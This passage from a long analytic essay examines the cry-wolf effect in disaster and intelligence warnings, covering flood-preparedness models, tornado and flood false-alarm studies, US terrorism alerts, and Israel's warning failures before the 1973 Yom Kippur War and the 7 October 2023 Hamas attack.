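| Trust gained after a hit | 0.1 |
| Trust lost after a miss | 0.1 |
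| Trust lost after a false alarm | 0.1 |
| Weight on memory (γ) | 0.5 |
| Memory lost in a year without a flood | 2.8% (a half-life of about 25 years) |
| Flood probability that triggers a warning | 40% |

A town with a memory of 0.4 and trust of 0.8 has a preparedness of 0.6, so a flood that it has been warned about does 38 per cent of the damage it would otherwise do. Three false alarms reduce trust to 0.5 and preparedness to 0.45, ignoring the slight fading of memory. The same flood, with an equally accurate warning, then does 48 per cent. In one simulation, a run of false alarms between years 430 and 440 made a flood in year 452 more destructive than it was in an older version of the model, where preparedness depended only on memory. Forecasters had correctly warned of the flood in both versions.

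In this model, false alarms do harm even when precautions are free, because they reduce the response to later warnings. In the older version, which left out trust, forecasters could keep losses low by warning constantly if precautions cost nothing. Sawada and colleagues found that with trust included, a very low warning threshold increased losses.

Simulations spanning 1,000 years led to two main conclusions. First, trust matters more in towns with high levees and few floods than in towns that flood often. Residents of the well-protected towns have little memory of floods to keep them prepared, and forecasters have few chances to earn trust by warning correctly. Second, as forecasts become more accurate, the best warning threshold depends more on how people react to mistakes. Forecasters should warn less readily if false alarms destroy much more trust than misses do, and more readily if misses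 do more harm.

The first conclusion depends partly on the assumption that warners earn no trust by correctly staying silent, so it may not apply to surprise attacks, even though they are rare too. Arland's minister had good reason to give her analyst credit for quiet months. If townspeople did the same, forecasters could build up trust between floods.

The model cannot show that the cry-wolf effect exists, because its equations assume that false alarms reduce trust. Sawada and colleagues also did not fit it to data on real floods. In their reply to a referee, *Response letter of hess-2021-497*, they called the equal weighting of memory and trust "somewhat arbitrary" and declined to recommend either more or fewer warnings, since the answer depends on local conditions. The model also omits education and other influences on trust, as well as any gap between the forecasters' record and what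 the public believes about it. Yet Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that the actual false alarm ratio in American counties did not predict the ratio residents perceived.

*Modeling the Dynamics of Social Preparedness with Regional Interactions* (2022) later extended the model so that people could learn from floods and warnings in other regions. The cry-wolf effect became stronger when the regions had different levees and flood frequencies.

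### Should warners wait until they are surer?

If false alarms do reduce the response to later warnings, forecasters might do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith calculated how much less often by adding a compliance rate, the share of people who act on a warning, to the cost-loss rule. In their simplest case, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100 per cent are equally common, and the compliance rate equals the warning threshold. Only 10 per cent of people respond if forecasters warn whenever the probability is above 10 per cent, while 90 per cent respond if they wait until it is above 90 per cent.

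When precautions cost almost nothing, the share of losses prevented is t(1 − t²), where t is the warning threshold. A threshold of 10 per cent prevents about 10 per cent of losses, and one of 90 per cent prevents about 17 per cent, because so many disasters then happen without a warning. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent, which prevents 38 per cent of losses. The ordinary cost-loss rule would set the threshold close to zero. Roulston and Smith noted that the British Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be hard to justify if everyone complied.

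They then varied how common the danger was and how sharply people reacted to false alarms. Raising the threshold helped most when high-probability forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent, raising it from 1 to about 30 per cent roughly doubled compliance, from 40 to 79 per cent, and cut the average cost by more than half. But for rare events and very intolerant users, the best threshold reduced costs by less than 5 per cent, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can seldom make about rare events.

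An intelligence service that withheld uncertain warnings of war to protect its credibility might therefore gain very little. The figures depend on assumed compliance curves, and Roulston and Smith acknowledged that the real relationship between false alarms and compliance was poorly understood. They also noted that people may copy their neighbours or react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best warning threshold would change over time.

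They preferred to solve this by publishing probabilities, because a forecaster who only says "evacuate" has to guess both the listeners' costs and their tolerance of false alarms.

Stating a probability can also protect the warner's reputation. Suppose the villagers think a shepherd boy is equally likely to be honest and accurate or inventing wolves that never come. If he warns of a 90 per cent chance of a wolf and none appears, the chance that he is honest falls from 50 to 9 per cent. If he warns of a 5 per cent chance, it falls only to 49 per cent. Even if his 5 per cent warnings are accurate, there is about an even chance that the first 13 will all be false alarms.

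## What studies of storm, flood and terrorism warnings found

Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them useful for studying the cry-wolf effect. The National Weather Service issues each warning for a particular area and period, and counts it as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there in that time. The false alarm ratio varies from place to place, so if false alarms weaken the response to later warnings, people should respond less, and suffer more, where the ratio is high.

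### Deaths and injuries

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared more than 20,000 tornadoes in the continental United States between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other influences, such as tornado strength and length of advance warning, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse, because the gains and losses would roughly cancel.

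These effects are large, but casualty records do not show whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons. For example, their storms may be hard to forecast and also hard for residents to see coming.

*Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) found a similar pattern across 127 Japanese municipalities in the floods of summer 2018, which killed or injured more than 700 people. Municipalities with a higher false alarm ratio had more deaths, more injuries and greater property losses. For all three, the estimated probability of a positive relationship was above 99 per cent. Municipalities with a higher share of missed floods did not have greater damage, and they had fewer injuries.

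That certainty is misleading, because Japan publishes very little about how well its flood warnings perform. Kotani and colleagues had false alarm ratios for only four prefectures and gave every municipality the figure for its prefecture, so their comparison of 127 municipalities is in effect a comparison of four prefectures. They also took the ratios from the 2018 floods themselves, assuming that earlier warnings had been about as accurate. The ratio had no clear relationship with crop losses, which favours an explanation based on behaviour, because residents can do little to save crops after a warning.

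### What people did when warned

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and completed 804 interviews. Each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio lowered the odds that someone had taken any protective action by about 2 per cent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 5 per cent. If 70 per cent of people act in one county, the first figure implies that about 66 per cent would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. Having a family emergency plan had a larger effect, roughly doubling the odds of acting.

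Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample took part. Because everyone in a county had the same ratio, the 804 interviews include at most 17 different ratios.

The largest survey study found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in total across twelve southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported acting on a tornado alert. The surveys were large enough to detect an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues found, a fall of about 18 per cent in the odds of acting for a ten-point rise in the ratio. Their standard errors imply that the true fall was probably no more than 6 per cent, and the odds may even have risen.

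The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Trainor and colleagues asked about an event a few weeks old, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older. About 30 per cent of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The average county had received only about 13 warnings in that time, so a single storm could account for a ten-point difference in the false alarm rate.

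### An experiment with road salt

An experiment can avoid comparing unlike places by randomly assigning people to different false alarm ratios. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a company that salts roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. On each of 60 nights, salting cost $1,000 of play money and leaving the roads unsalted in a freeze cost $5,000, so the action threshold was 20 per cent. Most of the 354 participants also received advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of a freeze passed a level that varied between groups.

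| Level at which the computer advised salting | False alarm ratio | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.16 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.17 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 1.00 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

A compliance score of 1 means people agreed with the advice no more often than others who never saw it. The group with the most false alarms trusted the advice least, followed it less than the two middle groups and made the most expensive decisions. But reducing false alarms below the normal level, in the second row, brought no significant improvement. In the last row, compliance fell sharply even though trust was highest, perhaps because the computer missed so many freezes.

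According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn described this experiment as the first controlled evidence of a significant, though moderate, cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. But Sawada and colleagues list it among the studies that question the effect, because cutting false alarms did not significantly raise compliance.

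The design made a large effect unlikely. The false-alarm ratios ranged only from 53 to 68 per cent, so in every group the computer was wrong more often than right when it advised salting. The group with the most false alarms also received bad advice, because it was told to salt at a 10 per cent chance of a freeze, when salting costs on average twice what it saves. Some people in that group may have ignored the computer because they had worked this out.

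Telling people the probability of a freeze helped more than changing the threshold. Among those whose computer used the correct 20 per cent threshold, adding the probability cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night and raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent without giving the probability saved only $16, which could easily be chance. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a similar game, also found that more people took the precaution when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations.

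Missed events can have the opposite effect to false alarms. In an experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, people bought protection over ten simulated seasons. Those who often got false alarms bought less than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted the all-clear.

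### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up the actual false alarm ratio with the one people believe in. Three further surveys concentrated on beliefs:

- Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed a tornado-prone region of the United States. People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.
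- Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates at a university in Nebraska. For each extra point in the ratio a student perceived, the odds of initially seeking shelter fell by nearly 1 per cent.
- *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* covers 997 residents of Kyushu, in southern Japan. Those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate.

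| Survey | Did perceptions follow the actual ratio? | Response as the perceived ratio rose |
|---|---|---|
| Ripberger and colleagues | Partly | Fell, through lower trust |
| Trainor and colleagues | No | No clear change |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | Students at one university | Fell |
| Lim and colleagues | No | Rose |
| Kyushu residents | No | Fell |

People's estimates of the false alarm ratio can be far too low. Lim's respondents put their local ratio at 39 per cent on average, when the true figure was about 87 per cent. Trainor and colleagues found that 65 per cent of their interviewees rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50 per cent in most of the areas. It is odd, then, that the actual ratio predicted these interviewees' behaviour and the perceived ratio did not. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without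 being able to estimate how often they occur, or perhaps the 17 areas differed in some other way.

Surprisingly, the odds of having acted in Lim's surveys rose by about 1 per cent for each extra point of perceived false alarms. Acting on warnings may have made people more aware of false alarms, because someone who goes down to the basement at every warning will notice how often nothing happens. Respondents' ratings of false alarms and accuracy were almost unrelated, and people who thought the alerts were accurate were also more likely to act.

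People also mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 per cent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have issued, and some of them thought the forecasters had lied. About 7 per cent meant a siren test or a malfunction. Residents may also consider a warning false if the tornado passes on the far side of the county, while the Weather Service counts it as a hit. By contrast, most people in the Kyushu survey accepted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level.

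People's stated intentions are weak evidence of how they will act. After a false alarm, 58 per cent of Lim's respondents expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions. But 55 per cent expected to look for more information before deciding, and 44 per cent expected to be more critical. Someone could sincerely hold all three expectations and still reach the shelter too late. In Carnation, the town with the faulty dam siren, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming.

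Together, the studies make a modest cry-wolf effect likely where people notice false alarms and blame the warner for them. They do not support the fable's version, in which people stop responding altogether after two or three false alarms.

### The American terrorism alerts, 2002–2011

The colour-coded terrorism alerts are a rare case in which the recipients were mostly governments and companies. Between September 2002 and December 2003, the United States raised the national alert level from yellow to orange five times, and no major attack in the country followed. After that it raised the level only for particular sectors: finance in August 2004, public transport in July 2005 after the London bombings, and aviation in August 2006 after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners.

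Each time the terrorism alert level rose, police forces paid overtime and companies posted extra guards, often with little explanation of the threat. Shapiro and Cohen stressed that the system depended on persuasion. By 2009, the task force reviewing it had found that broad alerts made people sceptical.

A cry-wolf effect could explain this history, but so could other things. The alerts were vague from the start, so a police chief might have ignored the fifth because it was vague rather than because of earlier false alarms. They were also expensive, and a city can run out of overtime money even if it still believes the alerts. No one outside the terrorist groups knows how many of the alarms were false, since the extra guards may have led someone to abandon a plot. A fair test would compare the responses to early and late alerts that cost the same and rested on equally good evidence.

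The retreat from nationwide alerts after 2003 may suggest that false alarms can make both the public and the officials who issue warnings more cautious, although better intelligence would also have allowed narrower alerts. In April 2011 the government replaced the colour-coded alerts with the National Terrorism Advisory System, whose alerts describe the threat and expire on a stated date unless officials extend them.

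### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

The UCL Warning Research Centre advises agencies to explain false alarms to the public so that people keep responding to warnings. But when Trainor and colleagues wrote about American tornado warnings, the National Weather Service had no official way to tell the public that a warning had been false, or to explain why.

The direct evidence for this remedy is thin. LeClerc cites research on warning devices for drivers that linked recognizing the cause of a false alarm with tolerating it. In the tornado interviews, people who defined false alarms as reasonable mistakes tended to perceive fewer of them, but this pattern did not hold up once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors. How people defined false alarms also did not predict whether they took action.

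The effect of explaining a false alarm probably depends largely on the explanation. If forecasters can show that a storm was heading for the town and turned away at the last moment, residents have good reason to trust the next warning. The people of Carnation knew that faulty equipment kept setting off their siren, so they had good reason to doubt it. Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 was an official's mistake, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction. In a later survey, according to Nautilus, at least one resident said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

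How people feel about false alarms may also affect whether they evacuate. In Kyushu, people who perceived many false alarms were less likely to evacuate, but the effect was weaker among those who felt positive about the false alarms. Lim's respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. An agency that presents a false alarm as a lucky escape and a useful rehearsal would build on a reaction many people already have.

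Explaining the method in advance seems to help less. In an earlier road-salting experiment, LeClerc told some participants how the computer arrived at its advice and that following it would benefit them in the long run, but they ignored the advice anyway. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* likewise found little evidence that explaining how forecasters reach a recommendation can replace giving the probabilities.

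### From households to cabinets

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people deciding whether to take precautions that require little time or money. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, and Sawada and colleagues cite an estimate that flood precautions cost about 2 per cent of the damage they can avoid. Calling up a country's reserves costs much more, and the cost-loss rule implies that a false alarm can therefore change a cabinet's decision more easily. If a false alarm lowers their estimate of the danger from 15.5 to 10 per cent, a householder whose precaution costs 2 per cent of the possible loss should still take it, but a minister whose precaution costs 12 per cent would no longer act.

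The same loss of trust could therefore do more harm in a government cabinet than among a town's residents. But a false alarm does not necessarily produce a strong cry-wolf effect, even when responding to it is expensive and unpleasant. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again.

Ministers are also more likely to remember a needless mobilization than residents are to remember a false tornado warning. Many residents hardly notice these false warnings, which may be why the cry-wolf effect is so hard to find. But ministers can ask the analyst what went wrong and inspect the evidence behind the next warning, which residents who hear a siren cannot do.

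The road-salting experiment is the closest of these studies to a minister's position, because the students who took part paid for each precaution and saw the result. It suggests that an intelligence service should attach a probability to its warnings instead of waiting until it is more certain. But the students had 60 nights to learn what a 30 per cent chance of a freeze meant in practice, while a minister may face only one or two decisions about mobilization in a career, too few to learn the same about a 30 per cent chance of war.

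## The Israeli assumption that Egypt would not attack

Israeli ministers in October 1973 did not have to work out what a 30 per cent chance of war meant, because until the eve of the attack military intelligence told them that war was unlikely. Its analysts had watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies gather. They explained the build-up with an assumption that Israelis later named the conception, which had two premises:

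- Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range weapons that could strike inside Israel.
- Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

An assumption like this can delay action even if nobody has ever raised a false alarm, so it is an alternative to the cry-wolf effect as an explanation for Israel's delay in 1973. The two can also reinforce each other, since a false alarm makes the assumption look right.

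### A good source and a sound inference

The first premise came largely from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser and later an aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Around 1969, in London, he offered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Brookings' *Enigma*, by a former CIA officer, recounts that Marwan supplied minutes of Nasser's meetings in the Kremlin, a complete list of Egypt's forces and the plan for crossing the Suez Canal.

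Marwan reported that Sadat would not fight until the Soviet Union gave him bombers that could destroy Israeli aircraft on the ground and Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv and so deter Israel from bombing Cairo. This made sense at the time because Egypt was planning a large campaign to retake the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, and it had no way to counter the Israeli air force.

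Israeli analysts went further than their source, reasoning that any Arab offensive would fail, that Arab leaders knew this, and that war was therefore years away. Each month without war seemed to confirm their view.

In 1972 Sadat decided on a new plan, which was to seize a strip of land across the canal, hold it under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and use the shock to start negotiations over the rest of Sinai. He did not need bombers for that. Marwan told the Mossad after April 1973 that Sadat now thought the missiles would protect an advance of about five miles. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later claimed that he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Zeira denied it. In August, according to Brookings, the Soviet Union also sent Egypt several dozen Scuds that could reach Tel Aviv. Egypt now had some of the weapons named in the first premise and was no longer waiting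 for the rest.

### Eleven days of signs

On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. People still dispute exactly what he told her. According to Brookings, he said a very sensitive source in Syria had reported that the Syrian army was in position to attack. When Meir asked whether Egypt would join in, he said he thought the two countries would cooperate, but he gave no date.

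Zeira and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, dismissed the warning the next day, and Dayan agreed with them, although he sent some tanks to the Golan. The military's Jordan specialist, Zussia Keniezer, had listened to the meeting from a back room and concluded that war with both countries was coming soon, but Shalev called him an alarmist.

| Sign | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| Hussein's warning, 25 September | It was vague and probably guesswork |
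| 850 Syrian tanks near the front, against 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, against 2 | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing 13 aircraft in an air battle on 13 September |
| Egypt calls up reserves, cancels leave and moves ammunition to the canal, from 1 October | It was an exercise, which the Egyptian press had announced |
| Soviet aircraft collect diplomats' and advisers' families from Egypt and Syria, 5 October | Zeira had no clear explanation |

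The exercise was a very good cover for the attack. After the war, Israel questioned about 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers and found that 95 per cent had learned of the attack only on the morning it began. Four of 18 captured colonels had known two days before. A spy in almost any Egyptian unit would therefore have reported an exercise and believed it was one.

On 3 October, Meir and a few ministers met with Shalev, but nobody had invited Zamir. Shalev told them that the risk of war was low, and reminded Meir that his department had been right in May. She thanked him for calming her down.

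The Soviet evacuation was harder to dismiss, because an exercise would not require families to leave the country. Israel also intercepted a call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviets expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Zeira later testified that the evacuation had troubled him, but his department's 43-paragraph assessment that day again found a low probability of war. Israel's leaders started a large call-up only after Marwan told Zamir in London late that night that war would begin the next day.

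Most of these explanations were plausible on their own, but it was much less likely that all of them were true in the same fortnight. Israel needed several of them to be true at once, because an Egyptian exercise did not explain Syria's tanks, nor did Syrian nervousness explain why Soviet families were leaving Cairo.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 2 per cent chance of attack and sees four signs, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. One sign raises the chance to about 6 per cent, and the analyst might reasonably change nothing. If the signs are independent, together they raise it to 62 per cent. An analyst who dismisses each sign and returns to 2 per cent before looking at the next will never get above about 6 per cent. The real signs were not fully independent, but the evacuation was probably much more than three times as likely if an attack was coming as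 if it was not.

### What would have changed their minds?

Every analyst has to start from some belief about the enemy, and in 1971 the conception was reasonable. To tell a reasonable belief from a fixed assumption, we can ask the analyst what evidence would overturn it, preferably before that evidence arrives. An analyst with a reasonable belief can answer, and changes their estimate when the evidence appears.

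Israeli analysts at first treated the arrival of long-range weapons as the sign that would change their estimate that Egypt would not attack, but they kept the estimate after the Scuds arrived. Watching for bombers was also a poor test, because it could reveal only preparations for the large war that Sadat had given up. The analysts could have asked what Egypt would do if Sadat had decided to attack without bombers. Egypt would have moved men, ammunition and bridging equipment to the canal, and it was doing so.

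Israel had hidden eavesdropping devices in Egypt, known as the "special means", and Zeira told the post-war inquiry that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. But scholars and former officers say that he refused to use them earlier because he feared that Egypt would discover them. Zeira denied this. Israel ran the devices a few days before the war, but only for several hours, and they picked up nothing unusual. Other leaders had also counted on the devices and took the lack of alarming reports as reassurance.

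The inquiry ruled that sources lose all value if fear of losing them prevents their use when needed (quoted in Ilnai, 2026, *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*). Gilboa, in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, thinks the affair holds no particular lesson for intelligence. He is more troubled by a rare and crucial warning that arrived 22 hours before the war and went unheeded, partly because Zeira and the chief of staff did not talk enough. Yet Zeira's devices show how a belief can seem open to correction when it isn't, because he had named the evidence that would change his mind and then barely looked for it.

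### Rival assessments, a devil's advocate and a table

In 1974, a government commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed the failure on a doctrinaire attachment to the conception. Shlaim (1976) drew on the commission's report in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* and found that the analysts had ample and accurate information about enemy movements but misjudged their purpose. He also noted that Israel let a single agency monopolize the evaluation of intelligence, which no major Western power did. Intelligence officers in the navy and in the army's Northern Command had concluded that war was coming, but their assessments never reached the head of military intelligence.

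The Agranat Commission therefore recommended competing assessments. The Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the regional commands would all do their own analysis.

Competing assessments help only if they do not rest on the same assumption. In 1973 Israel had a second opinion from the United States, but James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, recalled that his side had believed "the Israelis know best". When Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, the Mossad helped assess the country, but it also managed relations with the Phalangists, a Lebanese Christian militia, and came to see Lebanon much as they did. The head of military intelligence did not want to clash with the Mossad or the defence minister, so he avoided judging whether the militia might massacre Palestinian civilians, which it did that September.

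Military intelligence also set up a small department, usually called the devil's advocate unit, to argue against its own conclusions. The unit's head reports directly to the head of the directorate. In 2008 the unit's head said that its alternative assessments had not often turned out to be right. That is expected if the main assessment is usually correct, but it also gives busy generals a reason to stop reading the alternatives. If the advocate has to object to everything, the objections don't show which assessments are wrong, just as Zeira's red parrot, which predicted war every day, gave no sign of when war was coming.

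Another remedy is a structured comparison, such as the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts write the rival explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, mark how well each item fits each explanation, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. In 1973, analysts using this method would have given a lot of weight to the Soviet evacuation and little to the Egyptian exercise, because a real exercise and a cover for an attack look the same from across the canal. Gilboa similarly recommends that analysts choose between at least two possibilities, and then keep testing the rejected ones as well as the chosen one.

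However, the table is only as reliable as the judgements in it. An analyst who was certain that Egypt needed bombers would have marked their absence as strong evidence against an attack.

The lessons Israel drew from 1973 created problems of their own. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, Israeli military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Decades later, Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, argued that the trauma of 1973 had left its analysts too cautious and too preoccupied with the next surprise war.

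### Is failure inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts thought such costs were unavoidable. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that reorganizing intelligence agencies cannot prevent strategic failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. He mostly blamed leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocacy and merging agencies, either take more time than leaders have or, as he put it, "create new problems in the course of solving old ones".

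Such reforms might create new problems. Worst-case analysis can make analysts lose credibility, as Grabo warned. Competing assessments let a minister pick the one that suits her. Merging agencies puts all the evidence in one place but leaves nobody to disagree. Betts makes this last objection to the joint centres that an American commission proposed in 2005, according to *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of a later book of his.

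It is hard to deny that some warning failures are inevitable, and Shlaim agreed that safeguards could make surprise rarer but never eliminate it. This does not mean that any particular failure was unavoidable.

Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar, replied in his book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) that pessimists had generalized too much from cases where the warning was poor. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned where and roughly when Japan would strike, and the navy used this to prepare an ambush.

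Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, also compared failures with successes, and listed 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. According to Burkett (2017), who reviewed Dahl's book for the CIA's journal, Dahl thinks Wohlstetter was wrong about Pearl Harbor. In Dahl's view, the Americans' problem was a lack of specific tactical intelligence, which they could not have gained by separating signals from noise more skillfully. He thinks preventing an attack takes both specific warning and leaders who are willing to accept it. Burkett objects that Dahl still blames the intelligence agencies when leaders refuse to listen.

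The night before the Yom Kippur War fits Dahl's view. Marwan's message named the day of the attack, and it prompted Israel's leaders to act when a huge military build-up had not. But it reached Israel only about ten hours beforehand, and Israel needed at least two days to mobilize its reserves. If leaders respond only to specific warnings, and those warnings come late, Betts's pessimism is justified for any precaution that takes days.

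### The attack of 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, invaded southern Israel. It killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. By then Israel had used competing intelligence agencies and a devil's advocate for decades, so the attack is a hard test of both.

The inquiries into the 7 October attack are unfinished. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reported that parliament gave preliminary approval to an independent state commission on 25 November 2026, by 65 votes to 50, and that three readings remained. Most of what is known comes from the army's investigations of itself and from journalists.

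The Israeli army admitted in its own summary that senior officers had underestimated Hamas's abilities and intentions, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). A panel of experts then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that the panel named six main causes, including a failure to engage with "Jericho Wall", a Hamas plan for a mass ground invasion. Israeli intelligence had uncovered the plan by 2018, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, but nobody told Herzi Halevi about it when he became chief of staff in January 2023. In July 2026, Roni Numa, the retired general who leads a further inquiry into the plan, said, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

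Having more than one agency assess the threat did not help. In a call at 3.30 that morning, the head of Southern Command told Halevi that military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, agreed that an attack in the next few hours was very unlikely. Both believed that Israel had deterred Hamas.

The head of the devil's advocate unit wrote to senior decision-makers on 21 and 26 September to warn of a possible Hamas attack. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that many junior analysts and border sentries had also raised the alarm. One of them was a non-commissioned officer known as "V". The Jerusalem Post reported that she had warned several times but could not say when an attack would come, and that a superior either held back her warnings or passed them on late and vaguely.

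In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who thinks conformity was worse in 2023 than in 1973. He says Zeira overruled many people in his directorate, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. IDA's evidence suggests that the juniors were less conformist than he believes.

The Hamas invasion did not really test structured comparison. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes an army investigation which found that officers received five signs, explained each one away and never made a structured assessment. Ilnai reports that they thought Hamas was either holding an exercise or preparing for an Israeli attack. Zeira's analysts had given the same two explanations for Egypt and Syria.

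Halevi was more suspicious than most. While he waited for the call, he wrote himself a note, "Do not think this is nothing", and listed two possible attacks, a landing on a beach and a raid through a tunnel. He did not imagine a mass invasion. He asked for reinforcements at both places, but no ground troops were sent.

The army's investigation also concluded that a single authority with the full picture would probably have ordered an alert. The Agranat Commission had wanted to divide assessment among more bodies because a single authority had been wrong. Betts would have expected the two inquiries to reach opposing conclusions. Still, one disaster cannot show that the reforms are useless, since an attack they helped prevent might never have become public.

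### Had similar signs proved false before?

One of the five signs was that dozens of Israeli SIM cards came on in Hamas fighters' phones. The first reports arrived at about 9 p.m. on 6 October. Over the next two and a half hours, intelligence officials reassured commanders that this had happened many times before, according to The Jerusalem Post. The army and the Shin Bet later confirmed, in a statement quoted by the newspaper, that the cards had also come on during previous incidents. JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7* reports that the agency remembered similar tests from the year before.

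Similar signs had appeared before without an invasion following, but some may have been connected to real plans. Ynetnews reports that Hamas had planned to invade during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, and postponed both times. It remains unclear whether any of the earlier activations belonged to those plans. If any did, they were signs of a real attack that came later, like the Dutch warnings of 1940.

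This is closer to habituation than to a cry-wolf effect. The officers had become used to an indicator, but there is no sign that anyone had previously predicted an invasion from the SIM cards or ordered an expensive precaution because of them.

Their reasoning was also partly sound, since the sign could appear without an attack, but weak evidence can justify an easy precaution. Suppose Hamas switched on the phones before every exercise and every attack, and held ten exercises for each attack. Based on the phones alone, the chance of an attack would then be 9 per cent. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and waking them would have taken very little effort. The main argument against waking them was that Hamas might notice and discover the source, but the army's investigators concluded that the division could have improved its readiness without giving the source away.

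## The alert of May 1973 and the late call-up in October

In the spring of 1973, sources warned Israel that Egypt and Syria would soon attack. The Israeli army prepared under an alert called Blue-White, but no war came. Records of what Israel's leaders said and did at the time only partly support the usual account, in which this expensive false alarm made Israel slow to call up its reserves in October.

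### The spring alert

By 1973 Sadat had threatened war so often that few people took him seriously. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* notes that a threat he made that April repeated those of 1971 and 1972, and that most observers remained sceptical.

Israel had also received a more specific warning in November 1972, when Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zeira, who had just taken over military intelligence, told Meir that the chance of the Egyptians trying to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". Elazar accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things". A few weeks later, Israel learned that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

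On 24 April 1973, Zeira told Meir and other ministers about new warnings that Egypt and Syria might attack within a month. Minutes quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* show that he again thought war unlikely, because he believed Egypt had no chance of winning. He suspected Sadat of exaggerating the danger to impress other countries. Meir distrusted this reasoning and replied that Israel's neighbours did not always act logically.

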